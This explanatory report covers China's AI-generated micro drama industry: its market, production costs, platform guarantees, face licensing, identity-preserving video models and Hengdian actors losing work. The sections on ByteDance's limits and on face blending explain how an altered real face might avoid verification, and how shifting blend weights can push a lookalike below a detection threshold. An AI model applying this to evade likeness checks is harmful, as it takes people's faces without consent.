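# Licensing Actors' Faces for AI-Made Micro Dramas in China

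## What micro dramas are and how AI came to make most of them

In August 2026 the Chinese actor Chen Yilong signed a contract that lets a production studio use his face in micro dramas generated with artificial intelligence (AI). Micro dramas are short serials that people watch on their phones. China's Civil Code gives people a portrait right, which is the right to control the making and use of their recognisable image. A likeness licence is a contract in which a person lets someone else use their appearance, chiefly the face, for stated purposes and for a stated time and fee. Micro drama studios had little need for such contracts while they filmed actors, but AI went from generating almost none of China's new micro dramas in early 2025 to nearly all of them by early 2026.

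### The format and its market

A micro drama (*duanju* in Chinese) is a series usually made to fill an upright phone screen. A full story runs 20 to 100 episodes, each lasting no more than two minutes and ending on an extreme cliffhanger, according to PetaPixel's *AI is Killing Off Chinese Microdramas* (2026). The official definition seems to be broader. Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026) defines the format as any series with episodes under 20 minutes, so government counts may include some longer serials.

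Before AI, crews shot these serials very quickly in compact studios. The Dazhi base in Zhengzhou, in central China, has more than 50 sets in just over 10,000 square metres, and it served more than 2,600 production teams in roughly its first year, according to a Xinhua report republished by the World Internet Conference (2026). People in the trade call such places *shudian*, a pun on Hengdian, the film-studio town in Zhejiang province where many screen actors live and work. *Heng* means horizontal and *shu* means vertical.

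The Italian trade fair MIA Market dates the micro drama industry to 2018. A Peking University team, 张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), write in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* that its rapid rise began in 2022. They credit smartphones, recommendation algorithms and an audience that has short stretches of free time and wants strong emotion. Bong (2026) reported for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, in *AI generated over 95% of China's new microdramas in Q1 2026*, that the market overtook China's annual cinema box office for the first time in 2024. In 2025 it passed 100 billion yuan (about 14.8 billion US dollars), nearly double the year before. More than 800 million people in China now watch micro dramas. Forecasts for 2026 range from the 120 billion yuan that Bong cites to the 200 billion that 张 and colleagues expect.

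Under the older business model for micro dramas, viewers paid inside the app to unlock episodes, and the producer had to recover its costs from those purchases. The China chapter of Chambers and Partners' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Haiwen & Partners, describes the model now displacing it. Viewers watch for free and see advertisements. The platform pays for marketing and distribution, and gives the producer a guaranteed base fee plus a share of the advertising revenue. The producer's income then depends on the size of the guarantee, how long people watch and whether they finish the serial.

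### AI's share of new titles

As late as November 2025, AI micro dramas were still something of a novelty. The Star's *AI rewrites China's drama scene* (2025), an AFP report, described *Strange Mirror of Mountains and Seas*, a serial full of dragon-like monsters that had more than 50 million views. AI had created almost everything in it, including the lifelike human characters.

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, gained about 1,000 AI and animated titles in October 2025 and 50,000 in March 2026, according to Yicai's *12万部涌入，AI短剧杀疯了* (2026). ByteDance, Douyin's owner, launched the video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Guan (2026) describes its effect on the industry in the financial magazine Caixin. Industry participants quoted by the World Internet Conference said more advanced models had raised the usable share of generated footage above 90 percent.

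The format also suits the technology's weaknesses. A producer at a Beijing company, whom Bong calls Junjun, said AI has very little sense of space, so characters drift out of position from one shot to the next. A vertical frame hides much of this because it shows less of the scene, and a character's face draws attention away from a slightly inconsistent background. The face therefore matters even more in an AI micro drama than in most filmed drama.

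The China Netcasting Services Association, a trade organisation, counted about 128,000 new micro dramas in the first quarter of 2026, of which about 122,000, or 95 percent, were AI-generated. On 17 September, Wang Xiaoliang, an official at the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), which regulates the format, said that China had released 430,000 micro dramas from January to August, 13 times the total for all of 2025. Wang said that AI accounted for more than 90 percent of them.

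If 430,000 is 13 times the 2025 total, that total was about 33,000, or 2,750 a month. In the first quarter of 2026, about 6,000 titles were not AI-generated, or 2,000 a month. Monthly releases of live-action serials (those filmed with human actors) therefore seem to have fallen by about a quarter at most, and probably by less, since the 2025 total already included some AI titles. AI reached 95 percent mainly by adding an enormous number of serials to the existing supply. Filming may have fallen more than releases did, because a live-action serial can take two or three months to make, so the releases of January and February largely reflect shoots from 2025.

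The association's AI figure also understates how widely studios use the technology. It covers only titles generated entirely with AI, without cameras or live actors, as Bong explains. A filmed serial with AI-generated backgrounds counts as live action. Each title counts once, whatever its length or quality, and some do not stay online. 祝 (2026) reports in *微短剧市场规模突破千亿元，广电总局回应AI短剧治理* that by mid-September the NRTA had taken down 68,000 rule-breaking micro dramas in 2026, and that AI titles made up over 90 percent of the content it dealt with. AI's share of releases is about the same, so the removals don't suggest that AI titles break the rules more often than filmed ones.

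The tallies also don't all measure the same thing. DataEye, a Chinese data firm that tracks the industry, found about 180,000 AI and animated dramas available on Douyin alone at the end of March. That is more than the official count of all micro dramas released in China since the start of 2025. DataEye's category must be broader, so its numbers are best not mixed with the association's.

### Viewing, revenue and jobs

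AI now accounts for more than nine in ten new releases, but live-action serials and older titles are still estimated to earn most of the revenue. The Chambers and Partners guide estimates that AI dramas brought in about 16.8 billion yuan in 2025, roughly a sixth of the market. For 2026, The New York Times' *How A.I. Is Transforming China’s Entertainment Industry* cites Chinese state media for an expected 3 billion dollars or more, out of a market of more than 14 billion, which is about a fifth. AI's share would be smaller if the higher forecasts for the whole market prove right.

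Data on viewing is patchier, and most of it comes from popularity charts. Dramas with lifelike AI characters held 38 places in DataEye's top-100 chart for January 2026, up from 7 a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry*. By May, 89 of the top 100 titles in Douyin's animation category were AI-generated, according to a DataEye figure reported by the Financial Times and cited in Gizmodo's *As That Whole ‘Tilly Norwood’ Thing Peters Out*. The animation chart leaves out filmed serials, so it cannot show whether viewers choose AI characters over human actors. An AI drama reached the top of the popularity ranking on Hongguo, ByteDance's micro drama app, on 5 April, which is better evidence on that point, though only a single case.

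Average audiences have grown too. China Securities Journal (2026), which counts AI serials with lifelike humans as animated dramas, reports that new plays per animated drama rose from 789,000 in January to 4.13 million in June. By June, serials with lifelike humans made up more than 70 percent of the titles. However, the newspaper attributes the rise to a few big hits, so the average is a poor guide to the typical serial. At Junjun's company, AI titles draw slightly larger audiences than live-action ones. She attributes much of this to curiosity about what the technology can do, and adds that viewers forgive flaws in AI work that they would not forgive in a human filmmaker's. If she is right, some of that audience may leave once the novelty wears off.

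Oversupply is another problem. Huang Haonan, who founded the AI drama studio Jiangyou Culture, told Yicai that AI short dramas are about to die because the number of new serials has far outrun the number of people available to watch them.

张 and colleagues estimate that micro dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025 and indirectly supported another 1.34 million jobs. The direct labour came to an estimated 36.85 million working days, an average of about 1,100 for each of some 33,000 titles. Yicai reports that an AI serial takes three to five people five to ten days, or 15 to 50 working days. Bong's figures are five to ten people for two weeks to a month, or at most 300 working days, which is still little more than a quarter of the 2025 average. Thousands of new AI serials can therefore appear without replacing the work lost when a much smaller number of film shoots are cancelled.

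### What a serial costs with and without actors

Cost is the main reason producers give for switching, but published estimates of the saving differ more than tenfold. Tang (2026), in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses*, puts a standard 60-episode serial at 500,000 to 600,000 yuan with real actors and as little as 200,000 with AI. At the other extreme, Barmack, in *Will Audiences Watch AI Actors?*, describes a 100,000-dollar live-action shoot being replaced by a 2,800-dollar AI production. The table compares these with three other estimates. The ratio in the last column is calculated from the first two columns, except in the World Internet Conference row, where it is a director's own estimate.

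| Source | Live-action (yuan) | AI (yuan) | AI cost as a share of live-action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 500,000–600,000 (60 episodes) | 200,000 or more | A third or more |
| Bong | At least 300,000–500,000 (costume drama) | About 100,000 | A fifth to a third |
| World Internet Conference | 300,000–800,000 (100 episodes) | No separate figure | About a tenth |
| Yicai | From over 100,000 to over 1 million | 70,000–80,000 | From under a tenth to over a half |
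| Barmack | About 670,000 (100,000 dollars) | About 19,000 (2,800 dollars) | About 3 percent |

Much of the spread comes from what people include in the cost of an AI drama. The Standard looked into one claim of 3,000 yuan and found that it left out the pay of a 20-member crew. Shen Mo, an independent creator, told Yicai that the video model costs him about 500 yuan an episode. For 60 episodes that is 30,000 yuan, less than half of what Jiangyou Culture spends on a whole title. Jiangyou presumably spends the rest on wages and other overheads. Barmack's figure of 2,800 dollars, or about 19,000 yuan, is lower than Shen's model bill for 60 episodes. It looks more like a charge for computing, or the budget of a very small production, than the full cost of an ordinary serial.

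The choice of live-action serial for the comparison matters just as much. Filmed micro dramas cost from a little over 100,000 yuan to more than a million, so a studio can make its AI work look cheap by comparing it with an expensive shoot. Genre affects the cost of both filmed and AI serials. Costumes and period sets make a filmed serial more expensive, but a producer quoted in China Daily (2026) put an AI costume drama at 200,000 to 300,000 yuan, which is about what the cheapest filmed ones cost.

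Polishing generated footage also costs money. Wang Ze, a director who works with AI, told Bong that hiding the seams can mean "doubling the compute", the processing power a studio pays for. He thinks professional-quality work costs more than people assume. Companies' own claims about their costs vary. Gizmodo cites a report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK that the Wuhan studio Manghe spends a third of the live-action cost, and a Financial Times report in which another company, Zeelin, said it spends a tenth.

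The estimates from Tang and Bong are probably the most useful for a finished serial of ordinary quality. Both give budgets for AI and filmed productions, and Bong's AI figure is an all-in cost from a working producer. The estimates suggest that making a serial with AI costs between a fifth and two fifths as much as filming it. A tenth of the cost of filming may well be possible at the cheap end of the market, where many of the new titles are.

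### Hongguo and its guaranteed payments

Most of these producers want to sell to Hongguo. By October 2025 it was China's fourth-largest video app by monthly users, and in January 2026 its daily users passed 100 million. Yicai notes that this put it ahead of the long-video platforms iQIYI, Youku and Tencent Video, which had spent more than a decade building their audiences. Hongguo's owner, ByteDance, also controls much of the business around it, including Fanqie, a web-novel platform that supplies stories, AI production tools, Douyin and advertising sales. Dai Zongqi, a Hengdian actress whose company makes shows for Hongguo, told Tang that it "pretty much has a monopoly on micro dramas". This is an insider's impression, not a measured market share, but it helps explain why Hongguo's terms influence what studios make so strongly.

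Under a programme called "A Thousand Micro-Dramas Plan", Hongguo guarantees a production company around 100,000 yuan for each AI project and 300,000 for each project with real actors. The larger guarantee does not favour actors once costs are taken into account.

By Tang's figures, a live-action serial costs 500,000 to 600,000 yuan, which leaves the producer 200,000 to 300,000 short after the guarantee. An AI serial costs 200,000 and leaves the producer 100,000 short. In both cases the guarantee covers about half the budget, and the producer has to make up the rest from its share of advertising revenue.

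A producer with 600,000 yuan, for example, could film one serial, collect 300,000 and hope to earn back the other 300,000. Or it could generate three AI serials at 200,000 each and, if Hongguo accepts all three, collect 100,000 for each. It would then be risking the same 300,000 yuan but have three chances of a hit instead of one, which is a considerable advantage in a market where a few titles draw much of the audience.

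With cheaper AI production, the guarantee can remove the risk. Junjun's company spends 100,000 yuan on a serial, so the guarantee covers the whole cost and any advertising income is profit. Jiangyou Culture spends 70,000 to 80,000 yuan, so a project that qualified for the guarantee would make a profit of 20,000 to 30,000 yuan before anyone watched it, after perhaps ten days' work. This gives studios good reason to make as many serials as Hongguo will take, and less reason to work on the quality of each one.

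Hongguo's editor-in-chief, Le Li, said that the company would raise its overall content budget by more than 40 percent in 2026 while maintaining its investment in live-action serials, and the NRTA has since promised financial support for them. But a live-action producer who wants the same safety as an AI studio has to keep the total cost below 300,000 yuan, 40 to 50 percent less than a standard budget. Yang, an actress who turned to producing in March 2026 after months without a speaking role, told Tang that her company uses camera assistants as camera operators and complete novices as their assistants, and that some sets lack even basic lighting. The company allows 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the whole cast, including extras, which is at most 7 percent of the guarantee.

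## How a real face becomes an AI character

An AI studio has no cast on set, but it has to decide what each character looks like and keep that look consistent through dozens of episodes. A person who licenses their face to the studio (the licensor) provides the look and does very little after that.

### From script to finished episode

By June 2026 Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, eastern China, was producing four or five short dramas a day, each with 30 to 44 episodes, according to Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One*. Its in-house system, Yudian, handles much of the writing. A worker types "script" and within seconds gets an outline that draws on viral trends and popular dramas. After a team leader checks the outline, the system produces the dialogue and a storyboard. A separate model grades the project on more than ten criteria, including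 the strength of the cliffhanger and the risk of problems in content review.

Three groups of one or two people each do the rest. One builds the characters and settings, another generates the footage, and the third edits it together.

Character design starts with still pictures. For the female lead of one romance, Qidian's artists tried several costumes and used prompts such as "increase skin texture" to make her look less artificial. Finished characters go into a digital library along with locations, props and lighting set-ups, and staff can reuse them in later scenes and productions. An operator can then give the video generator the stored pictures as reference images, together with a written prompt, so that the character looks the same in each shot.

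The prompt sets the length of the shot, the camera, the lens and what the character does. One Qidian prompt covers 15 seconds of a fight in a watch repair shop. The first three seconds are a medium shot in which a man called Barton roars and lunges for a pocket watch.

Results vary so much that people in the trade call this stage "drawing cards". Huang, who works at a Shanghai production company, generates the same shot three to five times before she gets a usable one. A single-seat sofa may become a two-seater in the next shot, or leather may turn into fabric. Industry participants quoted by the World Internet Conference said 90 percent of footage was usable, which is far above Huang's rate, though they may have used a lower standard.

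Keeping a character's face consistent is hard because a serial needs so many clips. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 generates clips of 4 to 15 seconds, according to its technical report (ByteDance Seed, *Seedance 2.0*, 2026). A two-minute episode therefore needs at least eight clips, and a serial of 60 such episodes needs at least 480. At Huang's rate, that means 1,440 to 2,400 attempts, and the lead's face has to match in every clip the editors keep. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance introduced in July 2026, doubles the maximum to 30 seconds and lets users extend a clip several times (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026).

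Studios usually no longer need to record the voice separately. Seedance 2.0 generates dialogue, background sound and video together. A studio can describe the voice it wants or supply a sample, since the model accepts up to three audio clips as references. ByteDance says the model's remaining faults include lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers.

Editors then assemble the clips and fix what they can. At Qidian, some employees retouch AI-generated faces in Photoshop. According to TechNode's *ByteDance launches AI studio for short-drama production* (2026), ByteDance's image and video app, Jimeng, now has a short-drama studio that handles the script, characters, storyboard, video and post-production in one place. Users can also replace a single shot or rebuild the audio.

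### What the licensor supplies

Actors who license their faces are typically asked for two or three photographs, half-length and full-length. *开价数百到上千元 AI短剧催生“买脸”生意* (朱, 2026) describes one such request, in a casting group notice that an actress showed the reporter. Under its terms, the studio would use the pictures in one named drama, and the actor would remain free to take other micro drama roles.

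The licensor does not learn lines, rehearse or act. An operator describes Barton's roar, and the generator produces a movement in response. Huang used to work in live action, where actors brought their own understanding of a scene. She told Sixth Tone that with AI, one or two people make almost every creative decision, including how the characters perform, and that the "pleasant surprises" of a film set almost disappear.

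A licensor therefore has no natural chance to object to a scene, unlike an actor on set, who reads the script and can refuse to do something. Someone who has sent in three photographs may not know what the character does until the drama is online, unless the contract gives them a right to check.

### Two ways to make a face

An employee at an AI drama company in Hangzhou, identified by the pseudonym Li Xin, told Zhu that studios can generate a face from a text prompt alone or build one from photographs of a real person and then alter it.

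The operator writes a prompt describing the character's age, build and features, and the generator produces a character not meant to be anyone in particular. The studio pays no licensor and needs no photographs. But developers train these models on huge collections of images, which include real people's faces. Niu Cong, a project coordinator at the Hangzhou company Versatile Media, says in Resonate's *Are China’s Viral AI Microdramas Helping or Hurting Film?* that it is "still very questionable" whether people authorised the use of all that material, especially the faces.

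When a studio starts from photographs, the character's resemblance to the real person depends on how much the studio changes the face. If it changes little, the character is a digital double, an AI-generated character made to look like a particular real person. Heavier changes can leave only a partial resemblance. Photographs give the studio a specific and unusual face to start from, which is hard to get from a written description.

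### How a generator keeps the face steady

According to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's architecture, so published research is a better guide to how this can work. *Spatial-Temporal Decoupled Reference Conditioning for Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) fully describes one method, which is built on an existing video model, LTX-2.3.

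A video diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video that fits the prompt remains. It works on a compressed numerical version of the video, called a latent. If the prompt is only text, nothing ensures that a character will look like the same person from one clip to the next.

Chen and colleagues compress the reference photograph in the same way as the video and attach it to the end as one extra frame. At each step, a process called attention relates every part of every frame to all the other parts, so all the frames can draw on details of the face. They remove the extra frame before the video is shown.

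This creates a new problem, which researchers call copy-paste, where the model may copy the photograph's pose, lighting and background along with the face, so that the character moves stiffly or ignores the prompt. Chen and colleagues reduce this by changing the photograph's coordinates in the model. Each patch of the video has a position (*t*, *i*, *j*), for its frame, row and column. In a video with *T* frames, each *H* patches high and *W* wide, the matching patch of the photograph gets the position (*T*, *H* + *i*, *W* + *j*). The photograph therefore comes directly after the last frame, close enough in time for the model to use, but none of its patches shares a row and column with a patch of the video. The researchers also flip, rotate, crop and recolour the photographs during training, so that copying them works poorly.

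The model is trained directly on likeness using ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns a face into a vector, or list of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when the directions match exactly. The penalty for each frame is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the generated face and the reference face, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.1, and a similarity of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.4. Another penalty compares each frame with the average of all the frames to limit how much the face drifts during a clip.

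When the model generates a video, it makes three predictions at each step: one without guidance (*v*₀), one with only the text (*v*ₜ) and one with both the text and the face (*v*ₜ₊f). Chen and colleagues combine them as follows:

*v* = *v*₀ + 5.0 × (*v*ₜ − *v*₀) + 7.5 × (*v*ₜ₊f − *v*ₜ)

Raising the 5.0 makes the video follow the prompt more closely, while raising the 7.5 pulls the character closer to the photograph.

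A still photograph contains no information about how a face moves. *Slot-ID* (2026) uses both a near-frontal portrait and a short video of the person. It turns them into compact data and adds this to the text prompt, aiming to preserve the person's identity as pose and expression change. If production tools work similarly, a studio would have good reason to ask a licensor for a short filmed session as well as photographs.

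Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine reference images, and version 2.5 accepts 30. In ByteDance's tests of video made from a starting image, evaluators gave Seedance 2.0 an average of 3.31 out of 5 for preserving that image, slightly above the 3.18 for its rival Kling 3.0. About 91 percent of clips scored at least 3, which ByteDance counts as usable, but only 39 percent scored 4 or more. At that rate, a studio that required at least a 4 would need an average of 2.6 attempts per clip on this measure alone, so Huang's three to five attempts are unsurprising. ByteDance designed the test, and the score covers the whole image, so it is only a rough guide to how well the model preserves faces. The company also concedes that consistency with several subjects needs work, which is a problem for micro dramas because they depend on confrontations between characters.

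### ByteDance's limits on real faces

ByteDance restricted Seedance 2.0 because it imitated real people too well. CGTN (2026) reported that a tester named Pan uploaded a picture of his face, with no text or recording, and the model generated a voice that closely matched his own. It is unclear whether the model had learned his voice in training or matched it by chance from his appearance.

On 9 February 2026, Jimeng's operators said they would stop accepting "real-human-like photos or videos" as references, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Jimeng and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot app, also began asking users to prove their identity by recording their face and voice. The system blocks direct uploads of celebrity faces, Sixth Tone reported that month. ByteDance added further safeguards after a dispute with the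 Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, over videos that used copyrighted characters and well-known actors' likenesses, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

These limits are a problem even for a studio with a valid likeness licence, because the generator may reject the licensor's photographs too. ByteDance solves this by verifying the person and then accepting their pictures. *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, ComfyUI's guide for users of its video-making software, explains the procedure. The studio uploads a portrait and receives a link. The person in the portrait opens the link on a phone or in a browser and passes a liveness check, which confirms that a living person is in front of the camera. This takes less than a minute. ByteDance then issues a Group ID for the person and an Asset ID for the picture, and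 the studio uses the Asset ID to put that face into its videos.

To add another photograph of the same person later, the studio enters the saved Group ID. ByteDance compares the new face with the verified one and accepts the photograph if the two match. The licensor does not have to take part again.

Chinese studios seem to have a similar route through Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service. According to APIYI's *Asset library*, Volcengine sells access to a store of approved faces as an add-on, which costs customers without a wider agreement a six-figure sum in yuan each year. APIYI is a reseller that includes the feature for free, so it benefits if the official price looks high. If the figure is right, a year's access costs more than some studios spend on a whole serial, and small studios would have a strong reason to use resellers.

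The procedure in ComfyUI's guide establishes that the licensor was present and that the face is theirs, but it does not involve the licence. A studio that keeps the Group ID could apparently go on generating scenes after the licence expires, or cast the person in a role the contract forbids. The licensor would have to notice the breach and complain.

Invented faces need no verification. ComfyUI's *Unlock Seedance 2.0 Real Human Video Generation* calls them virtual portraits and explains that ByteDance's server detects which type of image a user has uploaded. Anyone who can alter a real face until the server classes it as invented could therefore avoid verification.

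### Face swapping and face blending

A studio can also use face swapping instead of giving a video generator a photograph as a reference. Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's head in an existing picture or video. The software lines up landmarks on the two faces, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, adjusts for differences in pose, and renders the source face over the target. Jiang (2026) points out in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns* that a swap has a clearly identifiable source image. The movement comes from the target, so the person whose face is used still does no acting.

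Face blending combines several real faces into a new one. An encoder turns each face into a vector that captures features such as the outline of the face, the distance between eyebrows and eyes, and skin texture. The system averages the vectors, giving each face a chosen weight, and an image generator renders the result. The studio can then use that picture as a reference image.

Suppose an encoder described a face with just three numbers between 0 and 1. Real encoders use hundreds, and most have no such simple meaning. A creator blends two people, giving A a weight of 70 percent and B a weight of 30 percent:

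| | Face width | Distance from brows to eyes | Nose length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Person B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The blend's face width is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62, and the other columns are calculated the same way. The cosine similarity between A and B is 0.61. The blend has a similarity of 0.97 to A and 0.80 to B, so it resembles both people more than they resemble each other.

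Suppose a platform flags any face that scores above 0.95 against a protected actor's photograph. It would catch this blend if A were the actor. But if the creator changed the weights to 60 and 40, the similarity to A would fall to 0.94 and the face would pass, although fans might well still recognise it. After the actor Peng Yuchang's studio complained about a lookalike, Yang Jinwei, who works on AI authenticity at the Beijing company RealAI, said some creators keep enough resemblance for viewers to recognise a public figure but alter details to get past automated checks.

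A studio could also blend faces honestly, by licensing each one. But blending makes consent much harder to trace, because no single photograph matches the finished character.

### Template faces and the demand for real ones

Many studios have settled for the faces that generators produce most readily, so near-identical "template faces" recur across different dramas. Lu (2026), in *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem*, compared several serials, including *Mother-in-Law's Awakening* and *Twilight in Later Years*, and found that their middle-aged heroines had similar straight eyebrows and large double eyelids. They even smiled and cried in similar ways. One viewer complained on the social network Weibo that men and women of all ages were "using the same face". Others found it unsettling to watch several such dramas in a row.

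Li Xin blames the limited range of images the generators were trained on. Studios probably make the problem worse, because thousands of teams ask for the same stock characters, often with the same tools, and a library like Qidian's makes it easy to reuse a finished character in another serial.

In August 2026 Hongguo told creators to avoid highly similar faces across productions and characters, and asked them to check their own work and promptly change or replace any problem content. It also announced a campaign against "high-frequency AI faces", repetitive content and unauthorised material. Hongguo had a commercial reason to act. A *People's Daily* commentary that month noted that AI serials dominated new releases but still drew far less total viewing than serials with human performers. Template faces are only one possible reason for that gap, but a platform can ask studios to fix them.

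A studio that follows the notice needs many faces. Chen Shi, a director who spoke to 朱, said a micro drama may have only five or six leads but needs more than ten, or more than twenty, supporting characters. At 25 characters per drama, a studio with Qidian's output would need 100 to 125 distinct faces every day if it never reused one. Its staff could try to design them with prompts, but a few photographs of a real person give them a distinctive face immediately, for a small fee. Li's company began buying ordinary people's likenesses in large numbers in March and April, several months before Hongguo's notice, so the shortage of faces was already driving demand.

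Licensed photographs can solve only part of the problem. They give a character different features, but the generator still produces the smiles and tears, which viewers also complained about. Chen also said that studios use the cheaply bought faces mostly for extras, not leads. Those faces can make crowds more varied, but a more distinctive heroine requires either more careful design or a licence from someone whose face suits a leading role.

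## Actors in Hengdian lose work

Studios began licensing actors' faces in large numbers in March and April 2026, as actors in Hengdian were running out of work. A year earlier, most of them had about as much work as they could physically do, so they had little reason to consider such an offer.

### The boom of 2025

Between January and July 2025, more than 2,300 crews came to Hengdian to film vertical micro dramas, more than in all of 2024, according to Securities Times data cited in China Daily's *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy* (2026). Xinmin Weekly (2026) reports that crews shot 4,016 micro dramas there over the full year, with more than 70 crews filming on an average day. If each crew made one serial, that is about 330 a month through July and 340 a month afterwards, with no sign of a slowdown before the end of the year.

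Pay for lead actors rose with demand. In November 2023 a lead earned about 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day. By 2025 a company called Kunxing was paying a lead on one big production 70,000 yuan a day. Most actors earned far less. Cheng Qiao, who played leading and supporting roles in Hengdian, earned 800 to 1,500 yuan a day and a little over 10,000 in a good month, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). Standard working days lasted 18 to 20 hours, and some extras earned as little as 10 yuan an hour, according to McCarthy and Jiang's CNN report from Hengdian, *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene*.

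### How far work and pay fell

The state broadcaster CCTV reported that by July 2026, leading actors' pay had fallen by more than 50 percent and mid-tier actors' by more than 80 percent on average. Daily wages for the lowest-paid extras had dropped below 100 yuan. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) repeats these figures without giving a starting date or the number of actors behind them. It is also unclear whether "pay" means an actor's daily rate or total income, which would also reflect the working days many actors have lost.

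Other reports agree that pay for leads fell, but disagree on how much. 虎嗅网's *短剧行业寒冬* (2026) puts the day rate of top actors at about 10,000 yuan, down from between 50,000 and 100,000. The article calls this a drop of nearly 50 percent, but its figures imply 80 to 90 percent. In August, Hongguo responded to talk of actors' pay falling to 40,000 yuan a day by saying that the market sets pay, according to 华龙网's *短剧演员降薪到日薪4万* (2026). Lower-paid actors in Hengdian told McCarthy and Jiang about offers of 300 yuan a day for leading roles that used to pay thousands. CCTV's "over 50 percent" therefore looks safe as a minimum, though it combines people in very different positions.

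The mid-tier figure is plausible if it measures a fall in income. Luo Haoyu, an actor in Zhengzhou, told Sixth Tone for *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster* that his monthly income fell 75 percent, from around 20,000 yuan to roughly 5,000. At the height of the boom he was on set for up to 28 days a month. In the three months after the Lunar New Year in mid-February 2026, he worked 20 days. These figures work out to between 700 and 750 yuan a day in both periods, so he seems to have lost days rather than had his rate cut. Junlin, a 24-year-old actress in Hengdian who uses a stage name, filmed about 25 days a month in the spring and seven days in June.

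China Daily found that ordinary extras in Guangfeng, a smaller production hub, usually earned 100 to 300 yuan a day. In Zhengzhou, a 22-year-old named Shi got 110 yuan for a morning spent waiting to play a guard for a few seconds. The double-digit wage CCTV reported probably applies to the worst-paid extras, some of whom may have earned little more before. At the 10 yuan an hour that McCarthy and Jiang mention, a nine-hour shift pays 90 yuan.

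虎嗅网 also reports that live-action starts fell by 75 percent from a year earlier and that nearly 80 percent of Hengdian's studio space was empty. It reports a smaller fall in the number of crews working in Hengdian, where the weekly average for the first half of 2026 was down by just under a quarter. That average includes January and early February, before the slump, and may also count crews making films and longer series. There was little sign of a recovery by October, when a friend in Hengdian told the young actor Li Xiaolong that fewer actors were working there. China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) rightly calls this account anecdotal.

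The best-known actors have avoided much of the harm. Micro drama performers signed more than 40 brand deals in the first five months of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025. Meanwhile, one leading company that had signed more than 200 actors in 2025 released over 100 of them.

### What four actors did next

Wang Yuankai, 30, has no formal acting training. He worked as an assistant director, then acted in advertisements, and switched to micro dramas in August 2025 because his colleagues were doing the same. He made twelve in about half a year, usually playing a domineering boss or a father, according to 澎湃新闻's *短剧演员，开始“卖脸”* (2026). At his busiest, he filmed for 25 hours, slept for one, and filmed for another 18 or 19.

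He expected even more work in 2026 but made only two dramas in the six months to late June, both before the Lunar New Year. Those two are probably among the twelve, so he appears to have gone from about two serials a month to none. Producers still call occasionally, but they offer less than half his old rate and he turns them down. He now does part-time advertising work. He has also refused several offers to license his face, partly because the price was low and partly because he fears that AI and licensed faces together will leave even fewer roles for actors.

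Li Jiao'e, 32, moved to Hengdian in 2024 after years of unrelated jobs. He started with bit parts and worked his way up to a few speaking lines, often in comic roles, and people sometimes recognised him in public. In 2026 the group chats where actors shared openings went silent. "It's like it was raining, and then suddenly the rain stopped," he told The New York Times. He does not object to AI in entertainment, but thinks the industry should use it for something more imaginative than imitating people.

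Luo Xinyuan, 21, spent more than a year acting in micro dramas in Hengdian. When she arrived, one hotel might house many crews preparing to film. Now a hotel sometimes has one or two, or none. Since May she has played Huang Rong, a heroine from a classic martial arts novel, for visitors to the Hengdian World Studios theme park. In the summer peak she worked nearly 13 hours a day, but she told Chen that she felt more secure than when she was always worrying about her next job. Yin Jiaxuan, 25, was a theme park performer before he moved into micro dramas in 2024, and he now does both.

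Meanwhile, tourists have been paying a few hundred yuan since August to act in a complete short drama through a Hengdian project, according to Jiang (2026), in *Micro-dramas turn overseas viewers into on-screen stars as Chinese culture crosses borders*. Some producers were offering professional lead actors about the same amount for a day's work.

肖 (2026) reports in *霸总”摆摊卖菜，群演改卖凉皮，“家主”回家带孙子* that Xu Peng, 30, graduated in acting from the Central Academy of Drama in Beijing. He made nearly ten micro dramas between July 2025 and the Lunar New Year, and his producer told him to expect two more after the holiday. In March he learned that the company had laid off staff, dropped more than half of its live-action projects and moved several scripts to AI. He went home to Pingdu, in Shandong province, where he sells vegetables at local markets.

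The Straits Times' *Actor Xu Peng's acting jobs dry up due to AI* (2026) describes Xu's move from acting to selling vegetables as a change of career, but Xinmin Weekly adds that he first took over his grandfather's vegetable selling in March 2025, while he was between jobs. It became his main work after he lost roles to AI. Zhang Xiaolei's change was more abrupt. The Ankler reports that he appeared in roughly 200 micro dramas in about two years, but has had one booking in 2026 and now sells chillies for about 4 yuan a kilo.

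Other actors deliver food, teach acting or sell goods on livestreams. Livestreaming jobs may not be secure either, since Chinese state media estimate that AI hosts can do them around the clock for about a tenth of the cost.

Even a small fee is tempting to an actor who has no work for three weeks a month, because the studio needs only a few photographs and licensing their face takes almost no working time. But as Wang sees, each actor who signs gains a little money while helping studios do without actors, including those who refused.

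### Pressure to hand over a voice and face

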